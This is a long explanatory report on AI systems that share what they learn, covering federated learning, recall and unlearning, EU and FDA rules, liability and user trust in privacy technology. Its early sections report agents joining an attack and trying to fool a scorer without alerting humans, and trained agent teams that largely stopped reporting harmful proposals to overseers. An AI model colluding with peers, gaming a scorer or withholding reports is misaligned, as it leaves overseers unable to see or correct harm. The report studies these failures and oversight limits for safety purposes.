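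METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Nobody compared the group with agents working alone, however, and the investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period they studied, the group did not achieve its main goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

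About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. This similarity may have made sharing unusually easy. Agents often understood messages that seem too short for an outsider to follow, and METR suggests they had common context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

The figures also have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and was one of the models under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report, although METR states that the report mentions every removal important to its conclusions. The 90% figure covers only agents that used the board, a small part of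 the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

### Training agents to work as a group

The agents in the July incident had not been assigned to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of agents. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all of which run on the same parameters and communicate through a message board and shared files. After each task, training strengthens or weakens every agent's behaviour according to the group's total score, without estimating each agent's contribution. The agents therefore pass on lessons as text during a task and through their shared parameters afterwards.

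The group of eight specialists scored 39.0% on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. Groups of four scored higher, at 45.2%. The larger group beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. It did worse on two of the three programming tests.

Most of this gain came from extra computation. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as much text as the whole group, it recovered about four fifths of the improvement. Eight agents that never communicated, with a final step that picked the best answer, came within a point of the group on average. The clearer benefit of communication was speed. The researchers calculated that the group needed about a third of the time the single agent took and a little over half the time the eight separate agents took. The group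 did much better than the separate agents on office work that can be split into parts, but worse on web searches, where only one of the eight agents has to succeed.

The researchers, at a company called General Reasoning, also tested how the model behaved as training went on. In one scenario the agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, planted agents pressed them to join a cyberattack modelled on the July incident. The third asked engineers to sign a falsified safety report. The agents almost never did the harmful thing, but they became less likely to tell a human about it:

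| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported early in training | Reported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0% of runs |
| False safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |

In the third scenario, reporting fell to about 37% and then recovered, so the overall change could be due to chance. The declines in the other two scenarios lasted. During the same training, the share of groups in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they note that their experiments don't isolate the cause. They had no computing power left to train a single agent on the same tasks, so they can't show that the group reward was responsible,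 and other researchers have seen similar declines in agents that work alone. They also caution that their model is much less capable than frontier models, that they trained it for only 200 steps, and that the company structure they imposed may explain some of the behaviour.

The near-universal refusals are hard to reconcile with what happened in July, when over 90% of the established agents on the board joined a real attack. The models and their training were different, and the July agents had spent days on tasks they couldn't complete. A short test may also not reproduce the effect of hundreds of peers that have already joined. Until researchers know which of these differences matter, a high refusal rate in a test is weak evidence about how a large group will behave.

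The loss of reporting is easier to reconcile with the incident, in which no agent alerted a human, as Zarov and colleagues note. They plan to try rewarding agents for reporting concerns. If that works, operators will need a way to handle the reports, since 1,200 agents each reporting one concern an hour would send 28,800 a day.

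## Whether people can correct, recall or stop what a collective has learned

The agents in General Reasoning's tests kept refusing harmful acts but mostly stopped telling people about them, and people can't correct a problem they don't know about. This worry is usually called "loss of control", but the term covers four separate questions: whether people can see what the machines have learned, whether they can approve it before it spreads, whether they can remove it afterwards, and who is accountable for the harm it does.

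A system can make some kinds of oversight easy and others hard. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo's staff wrote the new limits, so they could read, approve and reverse them, and Waymo was clearly responsible. A hospital that trains a model with 19 other hospitals can refuse to install a new version, but it can't tell what the model has learned by reading its parameters, or easily remove one partner's contribution.

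### Two risks and a case for independence

Soltoggio and colleagues say the main risks of the collective they propose are that knowledge from other agents may be wrong or designed to deceive. They say information has always carried these risks, but a fast automatic network could make the consequences worse. They suggest that agents exchange knowledge only within a close group they trust or, better, test what they receive before using it and check that it fits their own objectives.

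The other risk is that an agent could pick up an unethical or illegal capability and pass it on before a person intervenes. Deleting it from some agents, or shutting them down, may not be enough, just as it is hard to remove something from the internet once people have copied it. The article recommends the same rapid sharing for cybersecurity, where one machine finds a defence against a new attack and the rest soon become immune.

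One proposal is to keep the agents independent, so that many agents with their own aims form a "democracy of AI" as a counterweight to a few large central models. Few organisations can build a large central model, since developing and training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Machines that add knowledge gradually might need less retraining.

Whoever runs a central server, or breaks into it, can change every machine at once. A peer-to-peer network removes that power, but in the designs so far, whoever supplies the backbone or base model still decides what all the agents start from. In the mask-sharing systems described earlier, every agent needs the same backbone, and an adapter for a language model works only with the model it was made for. The hubs that Soltoggio and colleagues expect large collectives to need would also bring back some central control.

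Agents with separate aims can still behave badly. Manheim describes "accidental steering", in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Closely related goals can make this worse, even when they are compatible. Agents can also exploit one another. Manheim's example is the energy company Enron. Plant owners who know how an automated electricity market sets prices can time their maintenance to change those prices, so Enron could legally profit from the market. Human democracies have courts to settle such conflicts, but Soltoggio and colleagues don't propose an equivalent for agents.

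Recall is also harder without a central server. A server's operator can send the previous version to all 1,000 machines. In a peer-to-peer network, the recall notice has to follow the bad lesson from machine to machine, and any machine that misses the notice can pass the lesson on again. If the notice reaches 99% of the machines, up to ten still have the lesson. If each of these would pass it to two others before somebody cleaned it, the lesson keeps coming back unless more than half of all machines refuse it. As in a vaccination campaign, enough machines have to be protected, which means they need a way to recognise the lesson. This recognition is easy for an exact copy of a file, harder for a note that another agent has reworded, and perhaps impossible for a change that averaging has blended into the parameters.

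Soltoggio and colleagues also suggest keeping knowledge in separate, labelled modules, which may be the more useful safety proposal. If an agent stores each skill in its own mask, people can delete one mask without changing the others. This advantage is lost once an agent blends several masks into a new one.

### Hinton's comparison of speeds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that digital systems have a basic advantage over people in sharing knowledge. A learner that relies on the peculiarities of its own hardware loses its knowledge when that hardware dies, and can pass it on only by getting another learner to imitate it. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Digital computers can run thousands of identical copies of a model, give each one different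 data, and average the changes. In his abstract for CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits of information and that people transfer about 10 bits a second if they are lucky. He said digital copies transfer trillions of bits a second, making them "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

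These figures compare how much the copies send with how much people understand. A copy might send a trillion numbers to report that one street has closed, which a person can say in a few words. The speed also depends on the connection. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters would take 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre, but 23 days from a phone that uploads a megabyte per second. Averaging also weakens what only one copy has learned, as in the experiment where merging two models cut their recall of new facts by more than half.

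Measured gains have been much smaller than Hinton's ratio. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018), which Hinton co-wrote, describes training networks on separate parts of a dataset while encouraging each to agree with the others' predictions. This method made it possible to use extra computers to fit very large datasets about twice as fast. The experiment didn't compare networks with people, so it can't refute his later claim, but it does show that imitation, which he calls slow in people, can be practical between machines. Each network could learn from the predictions of an outdated copy of another, so the computers rarely had to send each other parameters.

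Hinton's main point holds even if only one bit in a million is useful, because a trillion bits a second would still carry 100,000 times as much as human speech. People who review every lesson at reading speed could not keep up with that.

### Copies that learn on the job

Most chatbots don't yet learn this way. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a server running billions of AIs with humanlike abilities that keep learning while in use and can "copy and merge" everything they learn. He expects this within a decade or two. Each copy would learn one job the way a new employee does, and the merged model would in effect practise every job in the economy. Its abilities could rise quickly even if nobody invented a better training method.

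The argument is appealing partly because many skills require practice, and nobody has recordings of most jobs to train on. The need for practice also limits how fast machines can learn. A thousand copies can manage a thousand year-long building projects at once, but they still have to wait a year to find out how the projects turned out.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (2026), a critique of Hinton published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews, objects that large language models learn mainly when a company trains a new version, and that a chatbot only seems to learn from a conversation because software saves the text and feeds it back to the model. It adds that different hardware produces slightly different results, that one copy's data may raise a parameter while another's lowers it, and that learning from so many users would take an enormous amount of computing.

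The objection about real-time learning applies to most chatbots, though robot fleets and some experimental language models already learn from use. The hardware objection is weak, because averaging doesn't need results that are identical to the last digit. Conflicting updates are the familiar problem of heterogeneous data, which methods such as SCAFFOLD reduce. The extra computation is a more serious problem. Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, so a company that trained once on every conversation would need about four times as much as it would for running the model alone. It could avoid most of this by training only on selected conversations, but it would need a good way to select them.

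Another obstacle is that learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, on the basis of an algorithm he helped develop. Other leading figures disagree about how hard continual learning will be. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard its absence as a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more hopeful.

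Google researchers described a possible remedy in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While in use, their model holds new information in fast, temporary memory. It then stops taking input for a "sleep" phase and moves that information into small, previously inactive modules, which protects the old parameters. It also generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them and trains on the rest. In a test where the model learned new languages one after another, it performed almost as well as before on the earlier languages, while ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. The method works within a fixed design and under training rules that people set.

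The remaining issue is verification, because a model that learns from its work needs feedback on which attempts went well. Operators labelled every attempt in the 96-robot experiment, but nobody can do this quickly for legal advice or hiring decisions. Mathematics is easier because a computer can grade the answers. Even in mathematics, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports limited success for a model that edited its own parameters. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another made no significant difference. Each session started from the original model, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. The researchers want a person to approve every model created this way.

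### Seeing and approving a lesson

People can most easily inspect a lesson when it is in writing. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in today's agents as "entirely explicit", because it relies on saved text files. A person can read, correct or delete these files. The article also imagines a future agent whose parameters change every night, which would leave no file to read. A company could compare the agent's answers before and after each night, but would find only the changes it tested for. Search Engine Journal warns that if Google adopts its sleep method in products, the models' knowledge will change on a schedule that nobody outside the company sees.

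Readable text also doesn't help if there is too much of it to read. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

Approval has the same limit. If 1,000 machines each propose one lesson a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all is a full day's work for 21 people. An operator can merge all the lessons first and have one person approve the new model, but a single bad lesson is then much harder to find. A more practical rule is to let harmless lessons through automatically and hold for review those that give a machine a new power, such as spending money or leaving its usual area. But somebody has to write that rule in advance, and a machine could learn something dangerous that the rule doesn't cover.

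### Removing what one participant taught

If a bad lesson gets past the reviewers, the operator can return to an earlier version, but this also discards the good lessons that came later. Unlearning is meant to be more selective. Federated unlearning removes one participant's effect, perhaps because a patient or hospital has withdrawn consent, or because the participant sent poisoned updates.

The ideal result is easy to define. If $A$ is the training method, $D$ all the data and $D_k$ the data of participant $k$, a removal method $U$ is exact if

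$$U(A(D), D_k) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D \setminus D_k)$$

The left-hand side is the model after removal, and the right-hand side is a model trained without participant $k$'s data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters.

Subtracting the participant's updates doesn't achieve this. Suppose devices A and B have equal amounts of data and train one parameter, starting from 0. The best value is 2 for A and 6 for B, and each device moves halfway to its best value every round.

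| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B train together | 2 | 3 |
| Subtract B's share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep only A's updates, at full weight | 1 | 1 |
| Train with A alone | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second round A sent no change, because B had already helped move the model to A's best value. If B had never taken part, A would have moved the model further. The record of A's updates doesn't contain that further change, so adding and subtracting the old updates can't recover it.

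The safe way to remove a participant's contribution is to train again from the start without it. All the other participants must then take part again, which may be possible with five hospitals but not with a million phones. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduce the work by splitting the data among separate models that vote on each answer. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model that used it. In their tests, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, but only 1.36 times as fast on a large, more difficult set of photographs. The savings also shrink as requests accumulate. In a system with 20 models, 20 random requests affect about 13 of them. Splitting a federation into small groups also loses much of the benefit of pooling, especially for small participants.

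Approximate methods are faster than retraining but leave some of the removed data's influence in the model. *FedEraser* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) has the server save participants' updates during training. When one participant leaves, the others do a little fresh training for each saved round, and the server combines the direction of each new update with the size of the saved one. The method was about four times as fast as retraining. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, saving ten participants' updates in each of 100 rounds would take 3.4 terabytes. The server must also see each participant's updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

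Another approach is to run training in reverse, so that the model gets worse on the data being removed. This can also damage its performance on other data, so the operator usually limits how far the parameters may move or trains on the remaining data at the same time. If only the departing participant has the data, that participant has to run the reverse training. A hospital might agree to do this for a patient, but an attacker has no reason to.

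### Checking that the lesson has gone

Comparing the result with a fully retrained model would be the best check, but it requires the retraining the operator wanted to avoid. Operators can instead use the membership tests described earlier to look for traces of the removed records. A participant can also plant a harmless marker in its own data, such as an unusual answer to a made-up question, and see whether the model still reproduces it after the data is removed.

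A model can pass such tests and still hold the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied existing unlearning methods to language models, then retrained the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models also recovered other forgotten facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. This is worrying for a collective that keeps learning, because ordinary training on a related subject might also bring back forgotten knowledge.

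Even rounding can undo unlearning. Companies often round each parameter to four bits so that a model will fit on a phone. If unlearning moved a parameter from 0.42 to 0.44 and both round to 0.4, the phone stores the same value as before unlearning. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after four-bit rounding. An operator therefore has to test the version on the phones as well as the one on its server.

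The effects of poisoned data are even harder to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods failed against several types of attack on image classifiers and language models, even with ample computing power. None of these three studies tested a federation, where the removal must also reach every participant's copy. Any other model trained using the shared one may also have learned what needs to be removed.

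Where selective removal fails, a regulator can order the whole model deleted. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Such an order works when one company holds the model, but in a peer-to-peer network the regulator would first have to find every holder.

Limiting each person's influence during training avoids some of these problems. Under strong differential privacy, the model would have been nearly the same without any one person's data, so there is little to remove. However, this reduces accuracy, as described earlier, and the protection weakens when many people ask for removal at once.

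### What a test before release can still tell

A safety test applies only to the version tested. If each update has a 1% chance of adding a serious fault, the chance of at least one within a year is 41% with weekly updates and 97% with nightly updates. If the operator tests every update and catches nine faults in ten, the chances of one getting through fall to 5% and 31%. Repeated testing therefore greatly reduces the risk, but it has to be automatic, and the amount of testing multiplies if each hospital or robot adapts the model in its own way.

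A system can also change without any update to its parameters. The coding agent in the previous section began refusing less often only after it had built up a memory of past tasks, so a release test would have missed the change.

Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that current AI safety regulation assumes a clear boundary between training and use, which continual learning will dissolve. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar point about technical safety research that assumes fixed parameters. Soltoggio and colleagues note that tests of a learning system have to continue while it is in use and measure how well it does its current task, what it has forgotten, and how well it applies old lessons to new problems.

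Tests during use can also mislead, because the system may have influenced the data. Manheim gives the example of software that predicts more crime in certain areas. Police then patrol those areas more and find more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction and goes into the next round of training. A correct prediction can also look wrong. If a hospital model warns that a patient is about to become very ill and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model trained on those records learns to give fewer warnings. Operators need some data that the model hasn't affected, such as cases from a hospital that doesn't use it.

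A release test is still useful for things that learning can't change. A robot whose motors are too weak to hurt anyone will stay safe whatever it learns. The same is true of an agent that has no means of making payments and can't acquire one.

### Rules for planned changes

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has specific rules for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include AI that selects job applicants and many AI medical devices. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. They must also let human overseers interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop. If a system breaks the rules, the provider must correct, disable or recall it.

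The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before release and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documents don't count. For example, if a hospital model retrains every month and the provider has documented the method and the minimum accuracy, each month's version can go out without a new assessment. The exemption no longer applies if the model starts to make predictions for children when the provider planned it only for adults.

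This gives companies a reason to think through changes beforehand, but for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act also leaves cars largely to separate vehicle law, and an ordinary phone keyboard isn't high-risk. The high-risk duties don't apply yet because a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

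The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
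- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

If a change follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A plan can cover automatic updates, changes for all devices, and adaptations to one hospital. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan goes through the usual review.

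Federated learning between hospitals fits both sets of rules fairly well, because one coordinator can test each new model before sending it out. The rules are much less suited to a collective that swaps skills on request, because nobody can list in advance which skills its members will acquire. The rules also depend on the manufacturer choosing the right tests. A plan that measures only average accuracy could let through a version that has a backdoor or has become worse for a small group of patients.

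### Who answers for the harm

Soltoggio and colleagues accept that responsibility may be unclear in a collective without central governance, where any agent can obtain knowledge, extend it and use it for its own purposes. One company's robot may learn something that three others change as they pass it on, and a fifth may then injure somebody by acting on it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, avoids some of this problem by focusing on the product that caused the harm. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can't escape liability because a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person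 can claim the full amount from any of them. If the technology is too complicated for the person to prove a defect without excessive difficulty, the court can presume one.

Injured people therefore don't have to trace a lesson to its source, though the companies may have to when they divide the compensation among themselves. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed outside a business. If volunteers run a peer-to-peer network on such software, there may be no manufacturer to sue, unless a company has built the software into a product it sells.

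The AI Act places the main duties on the provider, but a hospital or company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. If a hospital's own training changes a shared model in a way nobody planned, the hospital could take on duties it thought belonged to the coordinator. A federation's contracts therefore need to specify who may retrain the model and who checks the result.

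None of these rules will identify the participant that sent a bad lesson. Secure aggregation makes this difficult by design, but an operator can still record who took part in each round and which version each machine ran. If a fault first appears in the version from round 40, the operator can at least narrow the search to participants in that round and earlier rounds.

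## Whether people trust learning that keeps their data on the device

People rarely see the contracts, logs and cryptography that protect their data, so they decide whether to share it based on a few sentences and their opinion of the app or hospital asking for it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, raised the question of whether federated learning might give users "a false sense of privacy". Several later experiments are relevant to this question, though only one described federated learning to its participants.

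### What readers understand

Xian, Lee-Kan and colleagues, in *User-Centric Textual Descriptions of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Ad Tracking and Analytics*, asked 306 US adults to imagine a social media platform that earns money from targeted advertising. Each participant read one of ten descriptions of how the platform protected its users, with about 30 people reading each. The description of federated learning said that software on the user's device infers their interests and sends the organisation only a model of those interests, which the organisation merges with other users' models. A second version added that this protects users from the organisation's employees and from a break-in at its database, because the organisation still learns their interests but not their exact behaviour.

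Participants then judged whether five statements were true or false, such as one saying that an employee could see their exact behaviour. The median score was 2 out of 5 for both versions. Guessing at random between true and false would score 2.5 on average, but participants could also answer "don't know", which scored nothing. When the description also mentioned adding noise to the data, the median was 2 without the extra sentence and 3 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

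The extra sentence had no significant effect on understanding for any of the methods tested. According to Xian and colleagues, earlier experiments on health apps found that a similar sentence helped people understand differential privacy and made them more willing to share data. The results may not conflict, because groups of 30 are too small to detect a modest effect.

About half of the people who read about federated learning without noise thought the platform collected and pooled users' data. One wrote that "your data is pooled with other users so that everyone remains anonymous". The word "noise" also confused people, and some took it to mean random clicks or long pauses.

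However, a low score doesn't always show a misunderstanding. The researchers counted "false" as the correct answer to all five statements for every privacy method, including the statement that a criminal who hacked the platform could learn the user's behaviour. For federated learning without other protections, a firm "false" isn't justified, because updates can reveal some of the data behind them. Readers who answered "true" therefore lost a point for a defensible answer. The extra sentence similarly overstated users' protection from the organisation's employees, who may be able to inspect every update if there is no secure aggregation.

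Participants in the experiment rated how confident they felt about deciding whether to use the platform. This doesn't measure trust either, because someone who was certain they would never use it could give the highest rating. *Developing Textual Descriptions of PETs for Ad Tracking and Analytics* (Xian, Lee-Kan and colleagues, 2024), a poster about the same experiment, recommends that companies explain what data they collect, where they analyse it and who does so.

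### A real technology and an invented one

In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a privacy technology has to exist to persuade people. In November 2021 they recruited 1,500 people in the UK and kept the 1,457 who passed their attention checks. Participants imagined selling data about their driving, such as routes and speeds, through an online marketplace.

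One group read that the marketplace's operator could see all the data but gave buyers only statistics. Another read that the marketplace used secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. (Secure aggregation does this for sums.) The third group read about "Data Computation Protection", which the researchers had made up and described in much the same words. All three groups then answered the same questions on five-point scales:

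| Average rating | Operator sees the data | Real technology | Invented technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over own data | 2.99 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Trust in data buyers | 2.96 | 3.16 | 3.12 |
| Trust in the operator | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Willingness to share | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

Both technologies made people feel more in control, trust buyers more and become more willing to share. They didn't significantly change trust in the operator, although the operator made the promise that people had to believe.

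The choice of description had only small effects, except on the sense of control. It explained about 6% of the variation in perceived control, but less than 1% of the variation in willingness to share. A randomly chosen person who had read about the real technology would be more willing to share than a randomly chosen person from the first group about 56% of the time. General attitudes to privacy explained much more of the variation in willingness, about 15% as calculated from the published statistics.

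Agahari and colleagues found no significant difference between the real and the invented technology, but the real one could still have been more persuasive. The difference in willingness was 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so the real technology could have had an advantage of up to 0.2, which is most of its total effect of 0.25.

The researchers conclude that claiming to use a privacy technology can create a false sense of privacy. But the participants reacted reasonably, because both descriptions promised similar protection and anyone who believed the promise had a reason to share more. The experiment shows that people can't tell a real technology from an invented one by reading a short description. Most experts probably couldn't either if they had never heard of the two technologies.

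### Companies, non-profits and audits

In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Wang, De Viti and colleagues surveyed 494 US adults. Participants imagined that either a company or a non-profit wanted their medical record to help develop a treatment for a disease. Some read nothing about privacy, while the others read one of four privacy guarantees, either alone or with a statement about audits.

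The table shows what percentage of participants expected each protection when they had read nothing about privacy, and when they had read that guarantee without a statement about audits:

| Protection | Company, nothing said | Company, guarantee | Non-profit, nothing said | Non-profit, guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identities | 26% | 68% | 52% | 67% |
| Limiting access to authorised scientists | 37% | 58% | 43% | 42% |
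| Deleting data after a set time | 37% | 67% | 57% | 100% |
| Using data only for this disease | 37% | 74% | 76% | 84% |

People expected much more of a non-profit than of a company when neither had promised anything. Guarantees brought expectations of the company close to those of the non-profit for some protections. The company's guarantees had a statistically significant effect for every protection except limited access, while for the non-profit only the promise to delete data did. Wang and colleagues attribute the non-profit's advantage to a "halo effect", in which people who admire an organisation's purpose assume it also handles data well.

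Higher expectations did not clearly make people more willing to donate. With no guarantee, 58% would give their record to the company, compared with between 53% and 68% with one of the four guarantees. For the non-profit, the figures were 71% without a guarantee and between 68% and 89% with one. (The paper's introduction gives 89% for a non-profit that mentioned no protection, but its detailed results give 71%.) Averaged over all the groups, about 64% would donate to the company and 73% to the non-profit.

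The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each group had only 17 to 22 people. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Participants who expected their data to be used only for the stated disease were much more likely to donate, and the researchers infer that guarantees make people more willing to donate by strengthening that expectation. But the experiment didn't assign the expectation at random, and people who already trust an organisation may both expect it to respect their privacy and want to help it.

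Audits made little difference to people's confidence in the guarantees. Of those who read only that the company would remove identities, 68% expected it to do so, compared with 59% of those told that experts would check the technology and 67% of those told that anyone could check it. Audits also made little difference to willingness to donate, except when the company promised to use the data only for the stated disease. Then 53% would donate without an audit and just over 70% with either kind, but these groups had only about 20 people each.

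Only about 8% of participants gave the audits as a reason for trusting the organisation, and the comments from participants overall suggest why. Many worried about future break-ins, which an audit can't rule out even if it finds the system working today. The organisation that wanted the data would also appoint the expert auditors, so they were less independent than they might sound. One participant noticed this and found the arrangement "only partly reassuring".

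About half of the participants gave reasons for donating or refusing that had nothing to do with privacy. Some had lost a parent to the disease. Others refused to give their data for free to a company that would make money from it, and one said the company could buy the data for a reasonable price.

### Patients and app users

Patients may need little persuasion to share data for research. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* reports a survey of a patient panel whose members nearly all lived in the Netherlands. Of the 902 respondents, 64.6% strongly favoured reusing their health data for scientific research, and only 1.4% opposed it. If opposition is this rare, a better privacy technology could win over very few people. However, 62% of those who gave their age were over 60, and more than half of the panel didn't respond. People who join a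 patient panel and answer its surveys are probably more favourable to research than most.

Users of commercial apps may be harder to convince. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study *Exploring Perceptions of Federated Learning in Self-Tracking Apps*, reports that the participants, mostly female university students, liked the method's privacy features. But it was still critical that they trusted the company and understood what it did with their data. How willing they were to share data depended on how sensitive it was, and they preferred privacy to accuracy when accuracy was not essential. A small qualitative study of students can't show how common these views are among app users.

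### Choices about real data

All these studies asked people what they thought or would do, and answering had no consequences for them. In *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023), Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues instead studied people who shared real data from their phones. They recruited 123 people, mostly students in Zurich, and recorded 27,403 decisions, although only 89 people completed every phase.

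Participants chose how much data to share in 64 situations, which combined four phone sensors, four kinds of recipient and four purposes. For example, they could give a company none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of their location data for social networking. They first chose without payment. Over the next two days, an app paid them more for sharing more, and they could revise their choices as often as they liked. Real organisations had confirmed their interest in the data and could access what participants agreed to share.

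Payment reduced privacy by 44% on the first day and 46% on the second, compared with the unpaid choices. Some participants hardly reacted to the money, but others who had protected their privacy at first gave up much of it.

What participants had called sensitive matched their unpaid choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63. When they were paid, the match disappeared, and they lost the most privacy in the areas they had called most sensitive. But the app deliberately offered each person more money for the data that person considered sensitive, so the result may show only that people sell more when the price is higher, not that they are insincere about privacy.

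The recipient mattered in these real choices too. In the researchers' models of privacy choices, the recipient accounted for about 41% of the influence, the purpose 34% and the type of data 25%. When participants chose options that earned them more money, the type of data became the most important factor, at 45%, and the recipient's influence fell to about 25%.

### Sharing only what a group needs

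Pournaras and colleagues also tested whether a group could reveal less data by coordinating. Suppose a traffic service needs location data from 40 of 100 drivers. If only 25 share without payment, the service has too little data. If it offers everyone money and 80 share, 40 of them have given up privacy unnecessarily. By coordinating, the drivers could meet the service's needs with only 40 of them sharing.

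In the proposed system, software assistants on people's phones would work together, without a central server, to look for a combination of choices that gave the service the data it wanted with as little loss of privacy as possible. The researchers simulated this after the experiment. Each participant's assistant selected one of three sets of choices the person had actually made, either unpaid or on one of the two paid days.

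The researchers report that privacy returned almost to its level under unpaid sharing, with an average "privacy recovery" of 77% compared with paid sharing. The combined data also fitted the service's needs better. For a service that wanted a lot of data, the average mismatch was 6.2%, compared with 12.1% for unpaid sharing and 15.2% for paid sharing. The total cost was about 11% lower than when everyone was paid.

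The gain from coordination looks large when compared with paid sharing. Compared with unpaid sharing, coordination slightly reduced privacy but gave the service more useful data. Participants also never experienced the arrangement themselves. In practice, the assistants would ask some people to reveal more than others, and those people might refuse or want more money. People would also have to trust the assistants, which would know the privacy choices everyone makes on their own phones.

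### When trust is warranted

Trust is warranted when the protection exists and the person has good evidence that it does. A company's description of its protection is weak evidence on its own, because a dishonest company can copy an honest one's wording. Suppose ten apps claim to protect their users' data, but only seven do. If the claim persuades ten more people to join each app, 30 of those 100 people give their data to an app that doesn't protect it.

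Wang and colleagues cite cases of misplaced trust. GoodRx, a health company, promised never to share personal health information but shared sensitive data with advertisers. Non-profits enjoy goodwill, but one non-profit mental health helpline shared data with a commercial organisation. The researchers call exaggerated privacy promises "privacy washing".

A description of federated learning can be true and still mislead users. Raw data may never leave the phone, as the description says, but users can't tell from this what the operator could learn from an update. The term "differential privacy" is no more precise, since it covers both Gboard's strongest guarantee and its weakest, which by itself provides very little protection.

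Distrust can be mistaken too. Several participants in the health data survey thought that any system would eventually be hacked. They may be right, but a hacker would learn much less from a server that holds only merged models than from one that holds everyone's medical records. Someone who rejects both because they could be hacked overlooks the main benefit of keeping data on the device.

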